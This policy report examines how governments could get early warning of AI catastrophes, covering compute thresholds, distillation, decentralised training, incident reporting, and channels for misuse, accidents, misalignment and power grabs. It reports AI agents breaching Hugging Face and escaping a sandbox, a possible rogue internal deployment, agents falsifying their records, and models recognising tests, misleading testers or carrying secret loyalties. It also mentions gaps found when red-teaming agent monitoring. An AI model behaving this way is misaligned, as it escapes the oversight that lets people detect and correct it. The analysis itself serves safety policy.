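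Shavit presented the scheme as a set of technical problems still to be solved. A rerun may not give exactly the same weights, because small rounding differences accumulate when thousands of chips work together. Inspectors would also need a secure place to examine valuable data and models without copying them. If the smuggling estimates are right and hundreds of thousands of chips are already outside official records, a country could use those for a secret training run and show inspectors the rest.

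If Shavit's method worked, it would reveal much more than the other compute records do. Sales records show who could train a large model, location checks show roughly where the chips are, and customer verification shows who is renting them. With Shavit's method, an inspector could confirm how a developer trained a model. But this would not show whether the model is dangerous, so a government would still have to test it. While OpenAI's agents were breaking into Hugging Face in July 2026, for example, the company's chips were probably in their expected location, under their registered owner, and using an ordinary amount of power.

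## How efficient algorithms and decentralised training weaken compute tracking

Chip registries, cloud reports and legal thresholds rest on the assumption that a developer needs a lot of compute to build a dangerous model. This may be true of the first developer to build one, but later developers can get the same result with fewer chips because algorithmic efficiency (the capability obtained per unit of compute) keeps rising. Developers can also train one model across many small sites, leaving no single large cluster for officials to notice.

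### How fast a threshold decays

If efficiency rises by a factor of g a year, a capability that first cost C operations will cost, after t years:

C ÷ g^t

Suppose the first model that can help an amateur make a pathogen takes 10^26 operations to train, the threshold in California and New York. If g is 6, the same capability takes about 1.7 × 10^25 operations a year later and 4.6 × 10^23 after three years. The first developer would need 29,000 chips for a 100-day run, which would cost $140 million to rent. Three years later, a developer would need about 130 chips, at a cost of about $640,000. A government that watched only for runs of 10^26 operations would see the first developer and miss most of those that followed.

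The figure of 6 comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability. Algorithms improved while compute grew, which makes their effects hard to separate, so the researchers used three families of Meta's LLaMA models. Within each family, the small and large versions used the same data and methods, so the differences in capability came from compute. On average, capability rose by 0.168 units each time compute grew by a factor of e (about 2.7). Among leading models, capability at a fixed amount of compute rose by 0.297 units a year. To get a year's gain from compute alone, a developer would have needed about 6 times as much compute (e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168)).

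The result depends heavily on which family they used:

| Basis for the estimate | g | Cost of a 10^26 capability after one year | After three years | Chips for a 100-day run after three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 | 4 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^24 | 450 |
| Average of the three families | 6 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 130 |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 20 | 5 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^22 | 4 |

Ho and colleagues put the full range at 1 to 50. At 1, the threshold would never decay, and at 50, a few hundred chips would be enough after a year. They were suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to drop it.

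Other methods give lower estimates of g. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that the compute needed to reach a particular result in image recognition fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019, so g was about 1.7. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small language models with the public data and methods of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If these gains multiply, g was about 1.9.

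But Patel and Han's largest runs used 10^19 operations, a ten-millionth of California's threshold. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) explains that many innovations help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. So a threshold of 10^26 operations may become outdated faster than one of 10^23, and estimates from frontier models may exaggerate how quickly a group with a few hundred chips can catch up.

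### What developers disclosed in late 2026

Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that on 4 December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that the company had used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that set new performance records. Another co-founder, Sam McCandlish, said many had used far fewer. The forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) says McCandlish clarified that the count includes training after the initial stage. A commenter there guesses that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, used more than 10^26, which is consistent with Kaplan's statement because he said "most", not all.

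Lawmakers had expected the threshold to catch the leading models. In a client briefing on SB 53, the law firm Kilpatrick Townsend (2025) cited an Epoch AI projection that about ten models would use at least 10^26 operations by 2026. If a leading developer trains most of its models with less than that, California's definition leaves out many of the models it was meant to cover.

Anthropic probably still counts as a frontier developer under SB 53, because a single model above the threshold of 10^26 operations is enough. But the law requires a report only when a company releases a new *frontier* model, so Anthropic would not have to file one for a model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations, however good it was at hacking. A company that kept every run below 10^26 would have no obligations to California under the law. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese technology outlet's account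 of the post, reports that Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier this way even without deliberately slowing its research. European rules would still cover that developer if its models were trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

OpenAI's disclosure two weeks earlier is harder to interpret. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published the pretraining loss of 13 OpenAI models, all tested on the same sample of the company's own code. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Cotra and Denain (2026), writing for the evaluation group METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by 0.156 a year from February 2026, about seven times as fast.

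If better algorithms caused most of this, the 10^26 threshold is now becoming outdated faster than Ho and colleagues' data, which end in 2025, suggest. If OpenAI mostly used more compute, more of its models are above the threshold, and laws based on it will cover OpenAI better than before. The loss figures alone can't settle which happened because they don't show how much compute each model took. *gw's Shortform* (2026), a post on the same forum, argues that two years of delayed research and unused compute arrived at once, in which case the acceleration may not last. Some of the acceleration could also be a measurement artefact. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits its sample was small.

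A legislature could remove much of this uncertainty at little expense by requiring developers to report the compute behind each model, including models below the threshold. A regulator could then compare each model's compute with its test results and recalculate g every year.

### Compute spent after pretraining

A developer can make a model much more capable after pretraining, especially through reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's successful attempts at problems. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same pretraining loss, but their public versions scored 127 and 149 on Anthropic's index of general capability, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, 2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures and attributed it to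 reasoning models, which developers train with reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering.

Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that compute used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes to a model counts towards California's threshold. The total is hard to check from outside. A developer might use 6 × 10^25 operations for pretraining over three months in one data centre, then another 5 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning over the next six months in several others. The model would cross the threshold near the end of the second stage, long after officials looking for one large, continuous run had stopped watching. A cloud provider might also mistake the second stage for ordinary customer use.

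Counts of training compute leave out longer reasoning, because the developer or user uses that compute when running the model. The models in AISI's simulated network attack improved with a bigger token budget, without further training. A well-funded attacker could therefore get better performance from a model than its training compute would suggest.

Distillation avoids most of the computation needed to train a capable model. A developer has a strong model produce many worked answers, then trains a smaller one to imitate them. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described how it had trained Qwen-32B, an openly available model from Alibaba, on about 800,000 examples, mostly from its own much stronger model R1. The distilled model solved 72.6 percent of the problems in a mathematics competition. When DeepSeek instead applied reinforcement learning directly to Qwen-32B, the resulting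 model solved only 47 percent.

Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, so the cost of this distillation is easy to estimate. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens and the model went through them twice, it took:

6 × (32 × 10^9 weights) × (8 × 10^9 tokens) ≈ 1.5 × 10^21 operations

Five chips could do that in about nine days. Even with Qwen's original pretraining, the total was a few times 10^24 operations, well below every general legal threshold, because the compute used to train R1 doesn't obviously count towards a model that learned from it. An early version of New York's bill would have covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost at least $5 million, but renting the chips for this one would have cost a few thousand dollars.

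Officials are more likely to notice distillation in a developer's customer records than in chip records. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for distillation. The evidence came from Claude's usage logs. A developer would have no such logs if someone distilled its open-weight model on their own computers.

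### Training at many sites

Developers usually train in one place because the chips have to communicate constantly. In ordinary training, groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and repeat the same steps hundreds of thousands of times:

1. Each group processes its own batch of text.
2. It calculates a gradient, which is a list of how every weight should change to improve the predictions.
3. All the groups exchange their gradients and average them.
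4. Each group applies the average, so that all the copies stay identical.

A gradient for a model with 70 billion weights is 140 gigabytes, at two bytes per weight. Special cables inside a data centre can move that much in a moment, but an ordinary connection of one gigabit per second takes about 19 minutes. If each round of calculation took ten seconds, the chips would spend more than 99 percent of their time waiting.

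In 2023 Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, a method that lets the sites communicate much less often:

1. Every site receives the same copy of the model.
2. It trains that copy alone, on its own share of the data, for perhaps 500 rounds.
3. It subtracts the weights it started with from the new ones.
4. The sites exchange these differences and average them.
5. They apply the average to the shared model, adding some momentum from earlier updates, and start again.

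In the example above, each site would now work for 5,000 seconds and then communicate for 1,120, so its chips would be busy 82 percent of the time. If the sites also compressed each number from 16 bits to 4, that share would rise to about 95 percent. In the researchers' own tests, which used models with at most 400 million weights, eight groups of chips communicated 500 times less than usual and produced a model about as good as one trained normally.

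Others have since used related methods on larger models. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on a trillion tokens, using up to 112 H100 chips on three continents. The chips were busy 83 percent of the time, or 96 percent when all of them were in the United States. The run took 6 × 10^22 operations by the six-operations rule. Covenant-72B, one of the largest public examples, followed in 2026, with 72 billion weights and about 1.1 trillion training tokens, or roughly 4.8 × 10^23 operations. At most about 20 participants contributed at a time, each with eight of Nvidia's newer B200 chips, and the chips were busy about 94 percent of the time.

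These runs show that training over the internet need not waste much computing time, but they are tiny by frontier standards. Covenant-72B used about 1/200 of the operations in California's threshold and 1/1,000 of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, a leading model of 2025. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralised runs were growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. At those rates, closing a thousandfold gap would take about five years, but it may take longer because such fast growth is harder to sustain as runs get larger.

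Decentralised training can be inefficient even when the chips stay busy. As the number of sites grows, their copies of the model drift further apart between exchanges, and the averaged model tends to learn less from the same data. Each site also needs enough memory for the whole model.

Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across sites. Most of the work is generating attempts at problems, and a site can do this with only an occasional new copy of the weights. The site sends back text, which is much smaller than a gradient. Prime Intellect used this approach in 2025 to train INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion weights, on computers around the world. As developers put more of their compute into reinforcement learning, they will have less need to keep their chips together.

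If a developer divided a 10^26 run evenly among 20 sites, each would need about 1,450 H100s and use about 2 megawatts. None of the sites would stand out in satellite images or electricity bills. But the developer would still have to buy or rent 29,000 chips, which a government could detect through a registry that added up chips by ultimate owner, or through reports from all the cloud providers to one office. Decentralised training therefore mainly weakens methods that depend on finding large buildings or clusters. It makes recording who controls chips, wherever they are, more important. It is most dangerous when combined with smuggled chips or many independent owners, whom no registry would group together.

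### Updating or replacing the threshold

Governments can lower a compute threshold as efficiency rises. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions in SB 53, with its first report due by 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. The legislature would then have to act for any change to take effect. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic has argued since June 2026 for a threshold of 10^25 for large developers.

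That would help, but not for long. A tenfold cut makes up for about 15 months of progress if g is 6, and about nine months if g is 20. A legislature that amends the law every three years will usually be behind, so it would do better to let an agency adjust the threshold or write a rate of decline into the law. A lower threshold would also eventually cover many harmless models. California's revenue test would spare small companies most of the burden, but a threshold low enough to catch every efficient copy of a dangerous model would be impossible to enforce.

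Spending is a more stable trigger, because leading developers still spend heavily on compute even if single runs are small. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, estimates for Epoch AI that Anthropic's computing bill, including infrastructure, came to almost $10 billion from July to September 2026. A 10^26 run at $2 per chip-hour would cost 1.4 percent of that. Much of the rest goes on serving customers, but experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning also take a lot. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. A Michigan bill uses a spending trigger, which is close to regulating developers as companies. It covers anyone who has spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model, according to Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*.

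A spending trigger identifies the company but doesn't show what it is doing with its chips. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company log all its compute by type of work, such as research, serving customers or monitoring, and publish the totals. A developer could no longer avoid attention by splitting one large run into several small ones, since the log would include every chip-hour, but it could still label research as serving customers. Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method would not withstand determined cheating, but argue that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent.

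Regulators could instead use a model's measured abilities. Pachocki suggests pretraining loss as a common yardstick. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replies that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning. In Kaplan's figures, GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137 on the capability index, so a limit on loss could have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the stronger o3. A company could also make its loss look worse with almost no loss of revenue, because customers don't pay for low loss. It could look weaker on a broad set of practical tests only by making a worse product or lying.

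Kaplan adds that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards heavier reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to misbehave. In Anthropic's audits of four recent models, the score for misaligned behaviour fell from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest. Kaplan admits this is weak evidence, because the largest model was also the best at noticing that it was being tested. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the question. Still, if a rule counts the compute used in only one stage of training, developers can move their compute to another.

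Compute thresholds can apply before training starts, because a developer already knows how much compute it plans to use, whereas officials can test a model's capabilities only once it exists. A sensible law would use spending or planned compute to decide which companies must register, and test results to decide which of their models need strict safeguards.

### How long early notice lasts

The best defence of compute tracking is that it only has to reveal the first dangerous models. Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown made this argument in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023). Rising efficiency lets more people afford a given capability, but it also lets developers with the most compute achieve more. If every developer's chips become six times as productive, a company with 100 times as much compute as its rival is still far ahead. New dangers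 should therefore tend to appear first at the largest developers, and governments can use the time before others catch up to prepare defences.

This argument depends on the leaders using their advantage and on ideas spreading fairly evenly. A small company that discovered a much better algorithm and kept it secret could reach a new capability first. Scale-dependent methods make this somewhat less likely, because they give the largest gains to whoever already has the most chips. Kaplan's disclosure doesn't refute the argument, since Anthropic is among the largest buyers of compute, but it means officials should identify the leaders by their total compute rather than by the size of any one run.

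The lag between the best models and open-weight ones, whose weights anyone can download, gives a rough idea of how much time this leaves. In October 2025 Epoch AI put it at about three months on average. It later estimated that Chinese models, which include many of the best open-weight ones, had trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. In May 2026 the US government's testing centre at NIST judged DeepSeek's open-weight V4 Pro to be about eight months behind. These figures depend on the choice of benchmarks, and a model can lag less in hacking than in general ability.

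At a g of 6, efficiency gains alone cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of about 2.8 in seven months. A developer with a third of the leader's compute could therefore reach the same capability in about that time, even without distillation. A developer with a hundredth would need more than two and a half years. But once the larger of these two developers publishes its model's weights, everyone else needs only enough chips to run the model.

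Governments have more time to act if they learn about models before release. According to 机器之心, Anthropic had an internal model in August 2026 with almost the same pretraining loss as Fable 5.2, its strongest released model in December. By November, it had an internal model that scored 186 on its capability index, compared with 179 for Fable 5.2. If a company used a model internally for three months before releasing it, and an open-weight equivalent appeared seven months after the release, officials who knew about the model from the start would have ten months to act, while those who first heard of it at release would have seven. If someone stole the weights and posted them online, officials might have only a few days.

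## Which catastrophes each source can reveal in time

A few months' notice of a dangerous model helps mostly against misuse by outsiders, who must wait for access to it. An accident, a misaligned agent or a power grab can begin inside the company that built the model, before anyone else has it. Each kind of catastrophe also leaves different evidence, which different people see first, so a source that reveals one kind well can be nearly useless for another.

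### Misuse

The first sign of future misuse is often a test result. A model has to be able to attack a power grid before anyone can use it to do so, and its developer or a government tester can discover that ability before release. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) note in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that companies first use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months. Anthropic had Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before announcing it. If testers found a dangerous hacking ability in the first week, officials would have about five weeks to help software makers and electricity companies fix their worst weaknesses.

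After release, the evidence is in customers' accounts. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can see what people ask for, close an account and call the police, but it can't see what a customer does next. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) tested a set of reporting criteria on ten incidents and found that this commonly weakens reporting rules. A developer may see its model help someone with a weapon and never learn whether that person built it, yet most of the reporting duties in California's and the EU's laws begin only after harm has occurred, when the police would probably already know.

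The World Health Organization has a better rule for smallpox, which requires countries to report even a single case at once. Gomez and colleagues would treat a few AI events the same way, including help with weapons of mass destruction and the theft of a model's weights. They consider this justified when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without intervention, and nobody can see both the danger and its result.

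A careful attacker could also divide the work among accounts at several companies, so that no single developer sees anything alarming. European financial firms have to group computer incidents that share a root cause, and Gomez and colleagues propose a similar rule for AI. Only an office that received reports from all the main developers could group incidents across companies.

None of these methods works well if the attacker runs an open-weight model privately. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) summarises the memo its authors wrote for Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab about New York's RAISE Act. They point out that open-weight models make it harder for developers to observe incidents, and they want reports from the whole supply chain, which would include companies that host models or build products on them. They also describe how researchers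 at the University of Toronto showed in June 2026 that publicly available models running on local machines could power a worm, a program that spreads itself from computer to computer. This worm changed its strategy as it spread.

Reports from hosting companies would catch some attackers, but not someone who runs a model on a few chips at home. The first trace of that person might be a purchase of laboratory equipment, or the attack itself. Governments therefore need warning before a developer publishes a model's weights, because nobody can recall them afterwards. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) adds that users can get around an open model's safeguards by fine-tuning or jailbreaking it, so testers should examine it with the safeguards removed. Tests of closed models also give officials time to prepare. If a closed model can design a worm, an open one will probably be able to within a year, judging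 by how far open models have lagged behind closed ones recently.

### Accidents

Reporting works best for accidents, because the same mistake usually happens several times before it does serious damage. Suppose, as a hypothetical, that a certain kind of agent mistake causes serious harm one time in 100. On average, 99 harmless mistakes will come first. A company that recorded only a fifth of them would still have about 20 records before the disaster, perhaps spread over many months. The engineers who run the agents see these mistakes first and have little reason to hide them unless they expect to be blamed. The developers' own industry body, the Frontier Model Forum (2026), recommends learning from how aviation and nuclear energy share this kind of information.

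One company's report can also lead others to check their records. Matias and Zhang write that after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, developers quickly found similar incidents at other firms that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. Searching old logs for a known problem is much easier than noticing an unfamiliar one as it happens.

But many accidents will happen at the developers' customers. Matias and Zhang write that by early 2026 people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of agent tools, and that half of the downloaded agents were meant to work in unconstrained environments. A bank whose agent deletes the wrong records may see no reason to tell the developer, let alone a government. A reporting duty that applied only to developers would miss such accidents.

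Government testing is less useful for accidents than for misuse. Testers can check whether a model can do a particular dangerous thing, but they can't list every situation in which it might make a mistake. OpenAI accepts that some failures appear only once models are used in the full range of real-world situations.

Reports of past mistakes also give no warning of a kind of accident that has had no near misses. When someone first connects an agent to the controls of a chemical plant, its first mistake there could be a serious one. Officials would learn more from a disclosure of what the agent can control, because that information exists before anything goes wrong.

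### Misalignment

Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, writes that AI systems still seem relatively bad at concealing what they do, and that recent incidents involving misaligned agents left many traces in the agents' reasoning and in computer logs. In one case, OpenAI's monitoring flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The company stopped the run two and a half hours after that.

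A developer can act within two and a half hours, but a government could hardly find the right official in that time. For events this fast, the main thing a government can do is check beforehand that someone at the company is watching the agents and has permission to stop them.

Other signs develop more slowly. In 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the journalist Alex Heath that the company was slowing its training because unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment". According to Heath's account, quoted on the blog thezvi, OpenAI had paused training of its Astra model for two weeks and put a larger run on hold. The pause may well have been the right decision, but OpenAI saw the signs first, judged how serious they were and decided how long to wait. An official who learned of the pause from the interview would have had no way to know whether two weeks was enough.

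A system that hides its aims would be much harder to catch. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR judged it plausible that agents inside the developers could have started a "rogue deployment", in which they would keep working on their own without anyone's approval or knowledge. METR drew partly on models and information that the developers had chosen to share. Rein and Kaufman (2026), in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, found gaps in the company's monitoring of its own agents as of July 2026.

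If a developer's monitoring misses something, the developer can honestly report that nothing happened. An official reading the report can't tell whether the model behaved well or hid what it did. Rein recommends assuming that an agent may falsify what it writes, and protecting the systems that record its actions as carefully as any other critical security system. Governments can also run their own tests, but Matias and Zhang warn that reinforcement learning gives models an incentive to mislead testers and investigators, and that there is not yet a reliable way to minimise this.

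Compute records offer a little evidence that doesn't depend on what a model writes. Agents that run without permission still need chips, so a company that accounts for all its chip-hours might find some that nobody authorized. But a capable agent would probably try to hide its work inside a legitimate job, and a few misused chips among a million would be easy to overlook.

### Power grabs

Even dictators rely on other people to keep them in power, as Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar point out in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for Forethought, which studies the effects of advanced AI. Soldiers can refuse to fire, officials can resign, and any of them can warn someone. The report describes three ways AI could remove this check on their power.

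A leader could replace people with AI systems that obey only him or her. Several military commanders refused orders during South Korea's 2024 constitutional crisis, and their refusal probably prevented something worse, according to Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*. Obedient robots would not refuse, and a plotter who needs no human recruits would also have no witnesses who could betray the plan.

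An AI system could also have a secret loyalty, appearing to serve an institution while working for one person. An executive might order a company's research AIs to make the next model secretly loyal. That model would then help design its successor and pass the loyalty on, and a government might eventually buy a descendant to run its weapons. In April 2025 the three researchers thought it would be very difficult to make a prominent model secretly loyal without anyone noticing, because it would take a lot of technical work. That obstacle shrinks as companies hand more of the work to AI.

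Finally, a few people could have exclusive access to the strongest systems and might use them to plan a takeover, design weapons or break into military computers, while everyone else had only weaker models for defense.

An honest government could look for several signs of these preparations:

- an internal model far stronger than anything on sale, which only a handful of people may use
- executives who can use a version without safeguards, or switch off the logs of their own use
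- instructions that tell a model to put one person's orders above the law
- weights that have changed since auditors examined them, which a stored digital fingerprint would show
- a large amount of compute that no known project explains
- an army that buys all its AI from one developer

Most of these signs have innocent explanations. For example, a company may limit a model to a few people because the model is dangerously good at hacking. Two or three signs together would be more worrying, particularly if the company had also just dismissed the staff who approved changes to its models.

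Ordinary tests are unlikely to expose a model's secret loyalty, because the model can behave perfectly for everyone except whoever it secretly serves. Davidson and colleagues want auditors to also examine the training data, the training code and its change history. Employees may be the best source while companies still need them. Later, compute records might be the only trace plotters couldn't avoid leaving, and they would show a secret project's size but not its purpose.

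If the plotter is a head of government, reporting to the government can help the plot instead of exposing it. A leader with access to a confidential filing that lists the strongest unreleased model and the people who control it would know exactly whom to pressure. The developer might not notice what the government did with the model. Forethought points out that government contracts often forbid the company to keep any data, much of the work is secret, and legislatures often lack the access and capacity to check it.

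The obvious remedy is to share the information with more than one recipient. *AI-Enabled Coups* suggests sharing information about capabilities and compute use with employees, officials, independent auditors and legislators from all the major parties. Forethought's later proposals would have the US government log its own use of AI, treat the logs as federal records, and automatically flag suspicious behaviour to a court or a committee of Congress. Each additional recipient makes a leak more likely, so fewer people might be told the details of a dangerous capability than are told that it exists.

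A determined leader could dismantle many of these protections. But Davidson and colleagues argue that many people who might seize power are opportunists who would act only if they had an easy chance. Letting several independent bodies see what is happening could deny them that chance, even if it couldn't stop someone willing to fight for power.

### Comparing the channels

The table rates each channel by how likely it is to give an honest government a useful warning before serious harm. The ratings are rough judgements and assume that testers get access before release.

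| Channel | Misuse | Accident | Misalignment | Power grab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company disclosures | Fair: can report dangerous abilities before release | Fair: show what agents control, but not how they will fail | Fair: cover only what the company has noticed | Weak: the plotters may sign them |
| Incident reports | Fair: cover accounts on hosted models, but not private copies | Good: mistakes tend to recur before they do serious harm | Fair: visible failures leave logs, but hidden ones may not | Weak: a model that obeys its operator causes no control incident |
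| Government testing | Good: measures an ability before attackers can use it | Weak: many mistakes appear only in real use | Fair: catches crude misbehaviour, but a model may recognise the test | Weak: a secretly loyal model can behave well for testers |
| Whistleblowers | Fair: know about ignored test results, but rarely about attackers | Good: see shortcuts and hear warnings that managers reject | Fair: notice odd behaviour, but can't see hidden aims | Fair: may know the plan, unless AI has replaced them |
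| Compute and cloud records | Fair: can reveal an unknown developer, but not a small user | Weak: chips usually run normally during an accident | Weak: might show unexplained use, but rarely its cause | Fair: can reveal a large secret project, but not its purpose |

No channel is good at revealing power grabs, and American law on frontier AI is least developed for the two most promising channels, employees and compute records. A government that relied only on incident reports would be best prepared for accidents, the danger companies are most willing to discuss.

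### How much several channels add

It is tempting to conclude that five mediocre channels make one good system. Whether they do depends on how often they fail together, which a calculation with invented numbers can show. Suppose a misaligned agent is preparing something dangerous inside a developer, and the government relies on incident reports. The chances that each step succeeds, given that the earlier ones did, are:

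- the agent leaves a trace: 0.8
- the developer notices it: 0.5
- a report reaches an official: 0.7
- the official understands it: 0.9
- someone acts in time: 0.8

Multiplying them gives the chance that the channel works:

0.8 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.8 ≈ 0.20

So reports prevent the harm about 20 percent of the time, even though no single step is worse than even. Now add outside auditors, who succeed 25 percent of the time, and employees who talk to officials, who succeed 10 percent of the time. If the three channels fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 1 minus the product of their failure rates:

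1 − (0.80 × 0.75 × 0.90) = 0.46

But suppose the auditors only read the developer's own incident files, and employees know only what its monitoring has flagged. Then all three channels need the agent to leave a trace and the developer to notice it, which happens 40 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.5). To keep their overall success rates the same, the channels must work 50, 62.5 and 25 percent of the time once the developer has noticed. The combined chance is then:

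0.4 × [1 − (0.5 × 0.375 × 0.75)] ≈ 0.34

The two extra channels now add 14 percentage points instead of 26. The result gets worse if all three also send their warnings to the same office, which has to understand them and act:

| Arrangement | Chance of preventing the harm |
|---|---|
| Incident reports alone | 20 percent |
| Three independent channels | 46 percent |
| Three channels that all need the developer to notice first | 34 percent |
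| The same three, with one office that must understand and act | 28 percent |

In the last case, the chance is 28 percent. Even a fourth channel that carried every warning the developer noticed would raise it only to 29 percent. Better monitoring that let the developer notice 80 percent of traces instead of 50 would raise it to about 45 percent. A separate government test that worked only one time in ten would raise it to 35 percent, provided the test didn't depend on the developer and another agency could act on the result.

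Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, make the same point about technical safeguards with a more extreme example. If ten safeguards each fail one time in ten, independently of one another, all ten fail together once in ten billion times. If they always fail under the same conditions, they fail together one time in ten, and nine of them add no protection. Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often prefer a safeguard that fails for different reasons than the others over one that fails less often. The same is true of the channels through which governments learn about AI.

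The EU's Code of Practice partly reduces the dependence on a developer's own monitoring. According to the Future of Life Institute's (2025) summary, companies that sign must watch media reports, research papers and incident databases for signs of serious incidents, and give users and other outsiders a way to report them. This helps with detection, but the outsiders' reports still go to the developer first. Sending the regulator a copy of each report would easily fix that.

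### False alarms, speed and authority

A channel that catches more dangers usually produces more false alarms too. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that officials hear about 1,000 strange events a year and two of them are the beginning of a catastrophe. If analysts correctly flag 90 percent of the real dangers and wrongly flag 5 percent of the other events, they will raise about 50 false alarms and fewer than two true ones, so only about one alarm in 29 will be real. If each alarm stopped a company's work for a week, the company would soon take legal action, and officials would start ignoring their analysts.

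Officials should therefore begin by requesting logs, as with employees' tips, and order work to stop only if the case still looks dangerous afterwards. Gomez and colleagues also found that a fixed trigger doesn't work for harms that are always present, such as psychological harm among chatbot users, because it would go off constantly. They recommend watching for abnormal changes, as banks do when fraud losses rise above an agreed level. An agency could do the same with control incidents by asking a company why its monthly total had suddenly tripled or fallen to zero.

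Some events will be too fast for any of these sources to reveal in time. The EU's shortest reporting deadline is two days, and an agent can do a great deal of damage in an afternoon. Research could also move too fast for regular reports. If automation ever let a company fit a year's progress into a month, a quarterly report would cover three years' worth. Governments would have to agree with developers in advance on what must stop automatically, such as agents' internet access if monitoring fails.

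The developer also controls most of the evidence at the start. *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident* notes that the developer has the fastest access to it and a strong reputational interest in how the incident is explained. It advises the response team to secure logs and record the model's version before a preferred explanation becomes the official one. A rule requiring developers to do this automatically would help investigators even if they arrived a week later.

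Some warnings arrive in time but reach someone who can't act on them. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) argue that if reports sit in a state agency with limited authority, society bears the burden of reporting and gets little of the benefit. They find it odd that some state laws restrict the sharing of companies' assessments of internal use, since federal officials would have to deal with a serious threat to national security.

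How much authority an agency needs depends on the pathway to catastrophe. An official who learns that a new model can break into hospital software can warn hospitals without any power over the developer. But if a misaligned agent is running inside a company, only the company, or someone who can give it orders, can switch the agent off. The American and British testing bodies can't give such orders. To stop a power grab, the agency may also need help from a court or the police, since executives trying to seize power are unlikely to obey the agency's orders.

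Arnold and Llerena also want regulators to have investigative powers, because no standard form can include all the right questions beforehand. Nobody writing a form in January would have known to include all the questions outsiders had after the Hugging Face breach: how hard the sandbox had been to escape, what incentives the models had, and whether OpenAI had seen anything similar before.

Giving officials these powers is also dangerous. An essay in Lawfare predicts that fast-moving threats will make governments rely more on emergency powers, and that AI will strengthen the executive at the expense of the other branches. ARI proposes that orders to halt a model expire after 72 hours unless a court extends them, which would reduce this danger. Three days would usually be enough to get the logs, and an official with bad intentions could do less harm with an order that expired so soon.

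### Whether visibility could increase the danger

Some critics would go further and say that governments are safer not knowing. A president who sees what an unreleased model can do to an enemy's networks may want it for the armed forces, or may conclude that a rival country is about to have a similar model. *AI-Enabled Coups* describes competition between the United States and China as partly a security dilemma, in which each country improves its weapons to avoid falling behind and so gives the other a reason to do the same. A report meant to encourage caution could then lead a government to spend more on AI development and speed it up.

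Reports can also spread dangerous knowledge. A detailed account of how a model learned to design pathogens would be valuable to a hostile state. Even knowing that a method works is useful to a competitor, which can stop wasting money on the alternatives.

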